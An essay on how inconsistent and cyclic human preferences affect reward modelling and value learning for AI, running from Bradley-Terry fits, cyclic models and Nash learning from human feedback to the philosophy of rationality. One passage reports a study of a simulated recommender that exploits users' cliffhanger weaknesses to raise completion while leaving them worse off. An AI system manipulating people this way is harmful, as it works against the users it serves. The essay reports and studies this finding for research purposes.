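With two options and β set to 1, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 and which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, still describe as the standard choice for training language models on human comparisons. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as

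P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, which corresponds to utility. The model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

Developers usually start by fitting a reward model, which gives every answer a number, to make the annotators' comparisons as probable as possible. Then they train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula.

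Rewards are numbers, so they always form a ranking. What happens when the comparisons don't? Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and that every pair comes up equally often. Let x, y and z stand for the reward gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A). These add up to zero, since each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Fitting the model means choosing the gaps that maximise

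0.7·ln σ(x) + 0.3·ln σ(−x),

plus the same expression for y and for z. Because ln σ(x) = ln σ(−x) + x, the total equals

0.7·(x + y + z) + ln σ(−x) + ln σ(−y) + ln σ(−z).

The first term is zero whatever the rewards are. Because ln σ curves downwards everywhere, the sum of the other three terms is largest when the gaps are equal. The gaps add up to zero, so if they are equal, each must be zero. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair.

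The fit would be the same if the cycle used 60% or 99% instead of 70%, or if the person tossed a coin every time. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit depends only on each option's total wins, and here every option wins half of its comparisons. For example, A wins 70% against B but only 30% against C.

Whether this is a loss depends on where the cycle came from. It may not reflect anyone's inconsistency, since developers usually pool comparisons from many people. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each person is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time. If the cycle does come from one person, defenders of the defect view can say that she has no ranking, so the fit loses nothing. On the learning view, the cycle might have shown the developers where she was still working something out, but after the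 fit they can't distinguish her from someone who is indifferent among the three answers.

### Models that keep the cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a preference model that can represent a cycle, which the Bradley-Terry model can't. It represents each answer by a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and its score against another answer is the sine of the angle from the first point to the second. The function σ then turns the score into a probability, as before. If A, B and C are evenly spaced, the angle from each to the next is 120 degrees and its sine is 0.87, so the model predicts a 70% probability that A is preferred to B, and the same for B over C and C over A.

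To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cycles from AI answers that had been rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. No ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so three of the four Bradley-Terry scores were fairly close to the maximum.

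The circle has a limitation of its own. An answer that beats all of A, B and C would need to have all three of them in the half of the circle ahead of it, and three points that form a cycle never fit into half a circle. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats everything in it. They therefore add the two kinds of score together:

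score of A over B = [r(A) − r(B)] + cyclic part.

The first part is an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking, and the second works like Zhang and colleagues' model. In the 70% example, the rewards would be equal and the cyclic part would account for the whole pattern. The division is exact only if the points in the cyclic part average to zero. In a trained model they didn't, so the cyclic part had probably absorbed some of the ranking. A large cyclic part therefore would not by itself measure how inconsistent people are.

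A preference model only predicts comparisons. Developers still need to decide what a language model should do when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, treats this as a game between two language models that each try to write the answer people will prefer. The aim is to find

max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′),

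where π and π′ are ways of answering. The solution is a way of answering that no rival beats more than half of the time. In the 70% example, a model that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time. A model that gives each answer a third of the time never does worse than even.

The difference from ordinary training is clearer in a lopsided cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the most wins, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it the highest reward, and a language model trained only to maximise reward would always answer A, even though most people prefer C to A. The solution to the game is to answer C two-thirds of the time, and A and B a sixth of the time each.

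So far the practical gains from keeping cycles are modest. On RewardBench, which tests whether preference models pick the better answer, Zhang and colleagues raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. When they used their preference model to train a language model, it won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo than one trained with a Bradley-Terry model. But its answers were longer, and the AI judges in such tests tend to favour longer answers. After a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry versions did better in all four comparisons at the end of training.

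Huang and colleagues report somewhat better results. With the small language model, their combined model scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2, against 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger one, it scored 71.0% against 70.1%. They also trained language models by a method that emphasises the ranking at first and gradually brings in the cycles. On Arena-Hard, a set of hard questions, the resulting model won 46.8% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a model trained with Bradley-Terry rewards.

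This improvement is hard to attribute to the cycles. Under the paper's formula, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round of training and only about 42% of its full weight in the third, the round used for the main comparison. Both groups also tested their models on cycles they had constructed themselves, so these tests don't show how common cycles are in real human comparisons.

These models drop the assumption that people's choices reflect a consistent underlying ranking, but they replace it with a fixed cycle. A language model trained this way would cater to the scholar's circular preferences about contracts indefinitely, and developers would have no more reason than before to expect her to revise them.

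### Which departures count as errors

Noise is a poor description of many human failings. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day fails consistently, and a researcher who treated her failures as random noise would conclude that she prefers to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, made an early attempt to model false beliefs and temptation explicitly instead.

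In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Her route makes little sense if she wanted donuts all along, because another branch of the same shop was closer. Evans and colleagues suppose that she discounts a reward d steps away by a factor 1/(1 + kd), where k is a constant. This makes nearby rewards disproportionately attractive. From a distance she prefers the café, but close to the shop she prefers a donut, and she doesn't foresee this change. Beth discounts rewards the same way but foresees the change, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

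The researchers' program computes the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, given what the person did. In one test, the person chose donuts twice and the café once, and the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated her trip to the café as noise. The researchers showed Alice's and Beth's routes to 120 people, who also rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

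This was an advance on treating inconsistency as random noise, but the researchers had decided beforehand that Alice's preference from a distance was the real one and her preference outside the shop was a temptation. The agreement of 120 people suggests that this decision was natural, but it couldn't show that the researchers were right about any actual Alice, who might want a life with some unplanned donuts in it.

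Could an AI system work this out for itself from enough observations? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it could not, if behaviour is all it has to go on. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. The smoker's behaviour, for instance, fits each of these accounts:

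- She wants to smoke, and she is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and she smokes because that is simply what she does.
- She wants not to smoke, and at every step she does the opposite of what she wants.

Neither more data nor a more capable AI system would help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simpler theory, which is how scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a few lines of code to the program for the simplest account that fits the behaviour will run its planner on its reward function, and so produce the behaviour itself.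 A few more lines will produce a reward function on which the person wants exactly what she does. So this trivial account, on which nobody ever makes a mistake, is always about as simple as the simplest one.

A similar argument applies to the realistic account of a person, whatever it is. If we negate the reward function and also make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The program is barely longer, so we can't use a preference for simple theories to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

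Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the realistic account is much *more* complex than the trivial ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. They don't prove this, but they point out, for example, that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person's judgement of what is rational can change with how the question is worded. The argument from minus signs doesn't depend on this claim, and is damaging enough without it.

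They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, about what people want or what counts as rational, that observing behaviour cannot supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and mostly agree on them. One such assumption, built into the Bradley-Terry model, is that people choose the better of two answers more often than the worse one. For the dispute between the defect view and the learning view, this means that watching people cannot show that their inconsistencies are errors unless the observer already has a standard of error.

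In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposes that an AI system should start from the preferences a person shows in her behaviour and correct for a bias only if she would, at some level, agree that it is one. For example, if someone wishes she didn't have a prejudice, the system would disregard it. Such preferences about one's own preferences are called meta-preferences.

Armstrong illustrates the levels with two dessert examples. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supposedly ordered apple pie when offered apple or blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waitress told him there was also cherry. Most people have a meta-preference that their choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, also lets her choice depend on an option she doesn't take, much like Sen's guest with the apples.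 She would defend her choice by appealing to a preference one level higher, about when the rule should apply, and Armstrong's proposal gives priority to the higher-level preference.

This seems to me the most attractive answer to where the standard comes from. Savage would have disowned his first answers to Allais's questions, while Allais would have kept his, and an AI system could have respected both men's judgments. It also allows for inconsistencies that people want to keep.

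But the system has to find out what people's meta-preferences are, and it could influence their answers through its choice of questions. Armstrong suggests relying on data that the system can't affect, such as a person's behaviour over the past year, though the system would still have to infer meta-preferences from that behaviour. Meta-preferences may also conflict with each other. The proposal works best for people who have already made up their minds about their inconsistencies. If the learning view is right, many people haven't, and they might do so only by living with the conflict for a while.

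### What an observer can learn from irrational people

A person's biases can help an observer infer what that person wants, if the observer has the right account of them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a program could infer their rewards from their behavior. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they couldn't have checked the program's answers.

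In small random environments, some degree of bias made people's preferences easier for a program to infer than perfect rationality did, provided the program modeled the bias correctly. This was true of every bias tested except a distorted sense of gains and losses. The researchers had expected rational people's preferences to be the easiest to infer.

In a driving example, four simulated drivers differ in how much they care about speed, and each has to merge into a lane between two other cars. Drivers who plan far ahead all merge similarly, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about how much they care about speed. When drivers are short-sighted, those who care a lot about speed try to overtake by going off the road, while the others merge. The program gained 0.004 units of information from the far-sighted drivers and 0.696 from the most short-sighted ones, out of a possible 1.386.

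Random noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always chooses the better of two options, however small the difference, so her choices reveal only how she ranks them. Someone who fits the noise model makes fewer mistakes as the gap in utility widens, so how often she makes them reveals the size of the gap. This is also how Bradley-Terry models recover strengths of preference from simple comparisons.

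The benefit depends on having the right model of the person's biases. When Chan and colleagues had the program treat systematic biases as noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing the exact strength. This is evidence against treating all inconsistency as noise, but only for simulated people with biases from a list the researchers wrote.

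However, this is not evidence for the learning view, because the simulated people have fixed rewards and only the program learns anything. (Value learning is even harder when people's preferences change while a machine observes them.) Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which might help the robot learn a lot about them but would not help them learn about themselves.

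An observer can also use what it learns against the person. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day and tries to get users to watch to the end. Each user has tastes, such as a favourite genre, and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system given information about both got users to finish 77% of its videos, but left them 2.4 points a day worse off, on the paper's scale, than if they had done something else. When the system always picked the video closest to their tastes, users finished only 46% but gained about 3 points.

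## Inconsistency as unfinished deliberation

Filtering errors out of people's choices requires assuming that they already have settled preferences. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman think that many people are still working out what they want. In *Rationality as a Process* (2018), they compare a test of consistency to a photograph, which may show someone halfway through a decision and make her look irrational. In their view it is normal to have some contradictory preferences, and whether a person is rational depends on how she responds to them.

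They call the resulting theory inclusive rationality and develop it most fully in their book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). Dold, Harper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Process, rationality and human wellbeing* that the theory treats rationality as purposeful behaviour based on a person's own preferences and beliefs, within the limits of her surroundings and her mind. It sets no rules in advance for how her preferences must fit together.

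The theory is a form of the learning view, but it covers more, because Rizzo and Whitman also defend inconsistencies that people learn nothing from. The 2018 paper describes four ways people deal with their contradictions, some of which support the learning view much better than others.

### Bargains with oneself

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which tends to close the gap between the two prices. In 1935 the British economist Lionel Robbins described transitive preferences as a state in which a person has nothing more to gain from "internal arbitrage". Rizzo and Whitman take from him the idea that a person might become consistent after sorting out her conflicting aims, so there is no reason to expect her to start out consistent.

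People can resolve inconsistent preferences by bargaining with themselves. The psychiatrist George Ainslie suggested in 1992 that a resolution to give up smoking is like an agreement between a person's present self and all her future selves, in which each makes a small sacrifice on condition that the others do too. Whitman has described similar bargains between different sides of the same person. Someone who wants to lose weight but loves cake might allow herself cake only on Saturdays.

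This arrangement leaves both wishes as they were and makes them easier to live with. The cake lover might learn what it takes to keep to a rule, but she may not learn anything new about how much either wish matters to her. A defender of the defect view could also say that she now has a consistent preference for one slice a week.

Rizzo and Whitman don't expect bargaining to remove every inconsistency, because looking for them takes a lot of effort. A person with only twenty preferences has 190 pairs to check. Preferences that fit together in pairs can still conflict in threes, as in a cycle, and there are 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four. For every conflict she finds, she also has to decide which preference to change. Since many of these preferences concern options she will probably never face, Rizzo and Whitman conclude that checking them all would make no sense.

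Producing a consistent ranking is easier than the numbers make it seem. Someone can rank twenty options by adding them to a list one at a time, comparing each new option with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 69 comparisons, and the list can't contain a cycle. But she will have skipped at least 121 of the 190 possible comparisons, and her answers to those might not agree with the list.

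Even without this qualification, the cost argument shows only that tolerating some inconsistency is sensible. Inconsistency could still be a defect that isn't worth fixing, so people who hold the defect view as an ideal can accept the whole calculation.

### Wicksteed's blanket

Philip Wicksteed, in *The Commonsense of Political Economy* (1910), assumed that nobody's preferences are completely consistent. In one example, a man buys a knife for a shilling because it seems cheap, but refuses to pay a shilling for a pamphlet because it seems expensive. Yet if someone offered him either one as a present, he might take the pamphlet. He would then prefer the knife to the shilling, the shilling to the pamphlet, and the pamphlet to the knife.

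Wicksteed, a British economist, used the word "price" for the terms on which any alternative is available, whether or not money is involved. He argued that price affects even irrational or unthinking choices. In his example, a man lies awake half the night from cold, although he could reach a blanket without getting out of bed. Wicksteed called this irrational, but pointed out that the man would reach for the blanket if he got cold enough. Rizzo and Whitman generalise from such cases. They expect people to reduce their inconsistencies, consciously or unconsciously, as the price of being inconsistent rises.

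Their evidence comes from a study by Gary Becker and Yona Rubinstein (2011) of how Israelis reacted to suicide bombings on buses and in cafés. The risk to any one passenger or customer remained extremely low, but the attacks received enormous publicity and many people were afraid. Becker and Rubinstein expected people to work harder at overcoming their fear if they had more to lose by giving in to it. They compared passengers who bought monthly bus tickets with those who bought daily ones, and single people, who often go to cafés to meet someone, with married people. The bombings reduced bus travel and café visits only among those who had less to lose by staying away.

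This is good evidence that people respond to what a fear would make them give up, but the bus result has other possible explanations. Someone with a monthly ticket has already paid for the ride, and may have no other way to get to work. The study is also about an exaggerated sense of danger, which is a mistaken belief rather than a conflict between preferences.

A more general difficulty is that the defect view makes the same prediction, since the noise model implies fewer errors when more is at stake. If people become less inconsistent as the stakes rise, they could be working out what they want, or taking more care to get what they wanted all along.

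Wicksteed also thought that people are less inconsistent when they keep more of their alternatives in mind at once. In his example, a tourist spends half a day looking for the best exchange rate and gains half a crown, an eighth of a pound. He is pleased with himself until he realizes that he would scornfully refuse to work half a day for that sum. He seems to learn from the conflict that he had never weighed the money against the time.

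Wicksteed supports Rizzo and Whitman only in part, however. They play down his use of the word "irrational", but he also wrote that preferences *ought* to be transitive and expected a person of sound judgement to keep inconsistencies to a minimum.

### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1987 that people should aim for consistency in their thinking but can think without it. To deduce a conclusion they need premises, which they often reach by considering a question from several standpoints that can't all be right. Rizzo and Whitman apply this idea, which they call dialectical reasoning, to choice. In standard theory, a person's choices follow from her preferences and her options, but the theory doesn't explain how she came to have those preferences.

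They imagine a 20-year-old smoker wondering whether to quit. He values his health, but he enjoys smoking and dreads withdrawal. The harm is probably decades away, and medicine may have improved greatly by then. His father never smoked and died at 70, while his mother smoked and lived to 95, and he doesn't know how much weight to give this against the statistics. He plans to quit when he thinks about his doctor's warning, but drops the plan when he thinks about future treatments.

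Behavioural economists would often say that he wants to quit but lacks the willpower. They would model him, like Ben with his $500, as more impatient at the moment of choice than when he plans ahead. Rizzo and Whitman reply that this inconsistency may arise because the economists insist on explaining everything he does with one utility function. He had reasons for each plan when he made it. No single ranking fits all his decisions, but he is still making up his mind, and Rizzo and Whitman see nothing irrational in that.

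This is the most persuasive part of Rizzo and Whitman's case, but it fits some smokers better than others. Suppose one man changes his plans when he reads about a new treatment or when a relative falls ill. Another resolves to quit every morning and lights a cigarette every evening, for thirty years. The second man can give reasons too, but his plans change with his cravings, and weak willpower explains the timing better than deliberation. Rizzo and Whitman don't say how to tell the two men apart, and they allow that deliberation may never end. One could at least check whether a smoker's plans tend to change after new considerations arise or after he sees a cigarette.

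Rizzo and Whitman take their other example from the philosopher Frederic Schick. George Orwell had gone to fight fascists in the Spanish Civil War, but he did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along holding up his trousers. "A fascist" and "a fellow human being" both describe this man correctly. Rizzo and Whitman ask us to suppose that Orwell kept switching between the two descriptions, and would have shot under one but not the other. His preferences and his beliefs about the facts would be the same each time, so an observer might call him inconsistent. Rizzo and Whitman call him merely inconstant, because he acts sensibly on each way of seeing the man, and they think he may take his time to settle on one.

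The real Orwell doesn't seem to have wavered. In *Looking back on the Spanish war*, Orwell (1943) gives several reasons for not shooting. He was a poor shot, the man was running about a hundred yards away, and Orwell was thinking chiefly about getting back to his own trench while some aeroplanes distracted the enemy. But he held back partly because the man was holding up his trousers, and such a man "is visibly a fellow-creature". This detail changed how he saw the situation, but he reports no conflict that he had to think through.

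Equivalent descriptions can also convey different information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003), cited by Rizzo and Whitman, found that people tend to describe a treatment by its survival rate when survival is higher than expected. So a patient whose answer depends on whether the doctor mentions survival or death may have learned something from the doctor's choice of words. If so, her two answers are less inconsistent than they look.

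### Learning from surprises

Rizzo and Whitman's last argument comes from psychology and neuroscience. People and animals learn when an outcome differs from what they predicted. This difference is called a prediction error, and the simplest rule for learning from it is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the error the learner corrects each time. Suppose Fay has a learning rate of 0.5 and tries a new restaurant that she expects to rate 2 out of 10. Her first four meals are perfect, and then the chef leaves.

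| Meal | Old estimate | Reward | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | −5 | 7 |

Fay learns less from each good meal as her predictions improve, and then learns a lot from the bad one.

Blocking experiments, which Rizzo and Whitman describe from a review by Wolfram Schultz and Anthony Dickinson (2000), show how much learning depends on surprise. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. An experimenter then adds a tone to the light, and food follows as before. The animal doesn't learn to associate the tone with food. An animal that hadn't already learned about the light would learn about the tone after several trials.

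The rule can explain this if the animal adds up its estimates for all the signals present and compares the total with the reward. If the food is worth 10, the trained animal already predicts 10 from the light and 0 from the tone, so there is no error and the tone stays at 0. For the untrained animal, both signals start at 0 and the error is 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, both signals rise to 2 after one trial and eventually approach 5. Schultz and Dickinson also reported that dopamine neurons become more active after an unexpected reward and less active when an expected reward fails to arrive.

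Rizzo and Whitman conclude that errors drive learning, so an economist who finds people making errors may be watching them learn. They add that surveys can make an error look permanent when nobody keeps making it. Suppose a fifth of a firm's staff are always in their first year, and every new employee makes a certain mistake for a year and then stops. Every survey would find about a fifth of the staff making that mistake. This is a fair warning about evidence from a single point in time, and researchers can test whether an error persists by following the same people for longer.

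But a prediction error is a mismatch between what a person expected and what she got, whereas an inconsistency is a conflict among her preferences. She can have either without the other. Fay could always rank all the restaurants in town by her current estimates, so her preferences would be transitive even while she kept learning. The scholar with cyclic preferences about contracts could foresee all the dean's offers and never be surprised. The blocking experiments show that animals stop learning about a reward they can already predict, not that a person with consistent preferences would stop learning.

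Inconsistency and learning are also connected in two weaker ways. First, Fay's ranking changes as she learns, so someone who pooled her choices over several months would find them inconsistent. This inconsistency is a by-product of learning and doesn't cause it. Second, conflicting preferences can work as a warning. Someone who chooses the safe gamble but puts a higher price on the long shot has made two incompatible judgements about which is worth more to her. If there is a fact about this, at least one judgement is wrong, and she can know that before she plays either gamble. A person whose judgements were consistent but mistaken would get no such warning. This seems a better argument for the learning view than the one from prediction errors, but the update rule doesn't describe this kind of learning, because it compares estimates only with rewards, not with each other.

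The rule also takes the reward as given, so it describes how people discover what they like but not how they form or revise what they care about. Fay discovers how much she enjoys the food, but she never has to decide how much good food should matter to her.

Rizzo and Whitman borrow one more example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Small children can remember only a few words at a time, which helps them learn a language because they master short sentences before they attempt long ones. So a lasting limitation can help learning, but a short memory is not a contradiction between preferences either.

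### Fumagalli's objections

In the special issue introduced by Dold and colleagues (including Whitman), the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli defended standard rationality against Rizzo and Whitman. He made four objections, some of which resemble criticisms that Whitman and Rizzo had already answered in *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism* (2021).

Fumagalli defends the axioms. Completeness requires people to rank only the options relevant to their decision, so nobody has to check all 190 pairs. Transitivity protects people from losses, and they tend to revise cyclic preferences when they notice them. He also cites evidence that experienced traders and other practised decision makers violate the axioms less often.

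Whitman and Rizzo would answer that people have settled some of their preferences but not others. A person might have cyclic preferences among pizza, hamburgers and spaghetti but prefer all three to sushi. She has enough settled preferences to choose a restaurant, and she may reasonably decide that the cycle isn't worth resolving. Rizzo (2019), in *Inconsistency is not pathological*, likewise argues that consistency in individual choices may make no practical difference.

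Fumagalli's point about completeness is a good reply to the argument from cost. It is less effective against the example of the smoker, who has only two options, both plainly relevant, and still can't rank them.

He next objects that **standard theory can account for most of the examples**. The axioms apply to preferences at a single time, so they allow the smoker to change his mind. If people value an object more because they own it, economists can count owning it as part of the outcome. If someone takes the default pension plan because she thinks her employer recommends it, she is responding to information.

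Whitman and Rizzo share Broome's worry that redescribing the options could explain away any inconsistency. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff had proposed allowing a new description only if it matches how the person really sees her options. Whitman and Rizzo ask what anyone gains by then forcing her choices into a transitive ranking if her reasons were already good enough.

If standard theory can accommodate the smoker, defenders of the defect view can't treat every reversal over time as a mistake. But Rizzo and Whitman concede that the smoker's plans don't logically contradict each other, because he makes them at different times. Their best example therefore shows little about someone who holds conflicting preferences at the same moment, like the man with the knife and the pamphlet.

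Fumagalli also thinks that **inclusive rationality is harder to falsify**. A researcher can test whether a person's preferences are transitive and may find that they are not, but it is much less clear what behaviour would count as inclusively irrational. Even a sympathetic critic, Rajagopalan (2021), shares some of this worry in *Inclusive Rationality*. Rajagopalan wants the theory to pay more attention to struggle and to aspiration, which is the effort to acquire new values.

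In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Rizzo and Whitman reply that inclusive rationality is a research programme, like the theory of evolution, and that one tests such a programme through the hypotheses it generates. One such hypothesis is that people learn over time and find ways to control their own behaviour. They compare this to biologists' prediction that marsupials had reached Australia from South America through Antarctica, which led to a successful search for fossils there. They also suggest opioid addiction as a possible exception to their theory, since it may gradually destroy a person's ability to manage her own behaviour. Evidence for this would be that addicted people use few methods of self-control, or that the methods fail much more often for them.

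The fossil hunters, however, knew where to look and roughly how old the fossils should be, whereas Rizzo and Whitman don't predict how much people will learn, or how fast. They report that "if you look for a reasonable explanation, you'll very often find one", which is what worries their critics. The suggestion about addiction is more promising because it involves something that researchers could measure. Whitman and Rizzo take another promising idea from Rajagopalan's discussion of weakness of will. They suggest that a person may be irrational when she never weighs her conflicting impulses against each other and instead acts on each in turn. This would distinguish the man who smokes every evening from the one who is thinking it over, if someone could find out what goes on in their heads.

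Fumagalli finally objects that **the theory is no better as a guide to welfare**. Rizzo and Whitman hold that the right standard of well-being is the one a person would impose on herself. Fumagalli replies that some things may be good or bad for people regardless of what they think, and that the theory doesn't explain how a policymaker could identify people's goals or measure how well they achieve them.

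Rizzo and Whitman largely accept that they can't provide such a measure, but doubt that anyone else can. They describe themselves as agnostic about whether people are making mistakes, and think policymakers should presume that people are rational. The economist Adam Oliver, whose argument Dold and colleagues summarise, supports them on one point by arguing that when someone's choices conflict, a planner usually can't tell which choice is the mistake, or whether the person would regard either as one.

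This answer is reasonable for a government considering a tax on cake, because the government can decide to do nothing. It is less useful to the cafeteria manager, who has to put either the fruit or the cake at eye level. It also does little to help the smoker, who already knows that the standard is his own and is trying to work out what it is.

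## Inconsistency as a way to acquire new values

Rizzo and Whitman's smoker has to decide how to weigh two things he already values, his health and his cigarettes. People also come to care about things that once meant nothing to them, such as a religion, a craft or the welfare of strangers. Knowing their own tastes better is not enough to acquire such a value, and some writers think people have to act against their present preferences to do so.

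### Tastes to discover and values to acquire

The economist Charles Plott gave an influential account of learning as discovery in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, everyone has coherent preferences but doesn't always act on them. In an unfamiliar task, a person may choose impulsively and be swayed by biases. With enough practice and enough at stake, she makes considered choices that reflect the stable preferences she had all along.

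Plott's hypothesis still treats inconsistency as a defect, but one that goes away as people get to know themselves. It fits someone like Fay, who had to eat at the restaurant to find out how much she liked it. It is less convincing for a man who has no interest in nursing at 20 but has built his life around it by 40. Plott could say that the man's love of nursing was latent at 20, but if he would say the same about anything the man might have come to love, the hypothesis tells us very little.

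One rough way to tell whether a person is discovering fixed tastes or acquiring new values is to ask whether the order of her experiences matters. If her tastes are fixed, she should end up ranking chess and the cello the same way whichever she tries first. But if she acquires values from what she does, the first pursuit may change what she looks for in the second.

### March's case for foolishness

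James March, an American organisation theorist, thought that goals often come from action. In his 1971 essay *The Technology of Foolishness*, he questioned three articles of faith: that people have purposes before they act, that they ought to act consistently, and that they ought to decide by working out the likely effects of each option instead of relying on intuition or tradition. Someone who follows all three can justify an action only by a goal she already has, so she has no way to look for better goals, though she can get better at serving her current ones.

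March pointed out that nobody treats children as if their goals were already settled. Parents make a child do things she doesn't want to do, partly in the hope that she will come to want them. If adults' goals are still developing too, then adults should sometimes do things before they have a good reason to. March recommended play, by which he meant relaxing the rules for a while to try out others. Play only postpones consistency, because the player eventually has to stop or fit the new behaviour into the rest of her life.

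March returned to the subject seven years later in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978). He wrote that rational choice requires a guess about the future consequences of an action and another about one's own future preferences. Researchers had spent twenty years studying people's limited ability to guess consequences, and had only recently turned to the guess about preferences. The article opens with a student's question about whether the procedures that decision theorists teach could make people's decisions worse. They could, for example, by making people state precise goals too early.

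The 1971 essay makes five proposals, which are not equally good.

People can treat their goals as hypotheses to be tested. Decision theory allows them to doubt almost everything except their objectives, which are often what they doubt most. Suppose Gita thinks she wants to run her own business. She could test that goal by managing a friend's shop for a summer, and she might find that she does the job well but doesn't care about it. She needs some other standard to judge the result by, perhaps how absorbed she was or what she missed. The method therefore works best for someone who tests one goal at a time and keeps the rest fixed.

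March proposed treating intuition as real, though he didn't claim to know what it is. It might be only an excuse for doing things one can't justify, or it might draw on a kind of intelligence that theories of choice leave out. Either way, it brings to mind actions that a person's present goals would never suggest. This is a reason to consider those actions, but only a weak reason to think they are good.

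A hypocrite's behaviour doesn't match the values he professes. March suggested treating hypocrisy as a transition. He thought that a bad man who professes good intentions may be experimenting with becoming good, and that it is more sensible to encourage him than to insult him.

The proposal that inconsistency can help people acquire new values is the most important one for the learning view, because it explains what purpose an inconsistency could serve. Suppose Hugo has always said that charity is a waste of money, but begins helping at a food bank on Saturdays. If he had to be consistent at once, he could stop volunteering and learn nothing more, or he could announce a belief in charity that he doesn't yet hold. If he tolerates the mismatch, he can keep trying out the work until he knows whether to change his opinion or his behavior. The same reasoning applies to someone who professes generosity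 but is still stingy.

But many hypocrites are not trying out new values. A man may praise generosity for forty years because the praise is pleasant and requires nothing of him. In his first year, he looks the same as someone who is starting to become generous. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see whether the gap between his words and his actions narrows, or whether he at least tries to narrow it.

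**Treating memory as an enemy.** To be consistent, people have to keep track of what they have done. Someone who forgets yesterday's decision can act reasonably today and still do something that her old goals would have ruled out. Organisations achieve much the same by not comparing their decisions. In a 2013 interview with Dong and Workiewicz, March said that an organisation may attend to one group's goals today and another's tomorrow, and hope that nobody notices the combined effect. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes universities as "organized anarchies", which have unclear preferences and find out what they want largely by acting. But testing a hypothesis requires a record of what happened, so Gita will learn little from her summer in the shop if she can't remember what she expected from it.

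March proposed treating experience as a theory. What a person learns from her past depends on how she interprets it, and she can change the interpretation. A woman who regards her years in a failed band as wasted may come to see them as when she learned to work with other people, and she may then want different things. March knew that this comes close to self-deception. He thought the usual warnings against it should sometimes be set aside, but he offered no rule for when.

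In the interview, March also described a trap that makes some foolishness look sensible. How well someone does at an activity depends on its potential and on her skill at it. Suppose we multiply the two. Ines has 0.9 of full skill on the violin, which has a potential of 6 for her, and 0.3 on the cello, which has a potential of 10. The violin gives her 5.4 and the cello 3, so she plays the violin, gets better at it, and has even less reason to pick up the cello. Yet if she raised her cello skill above 0.6, she would do better than she ever could on the violin.

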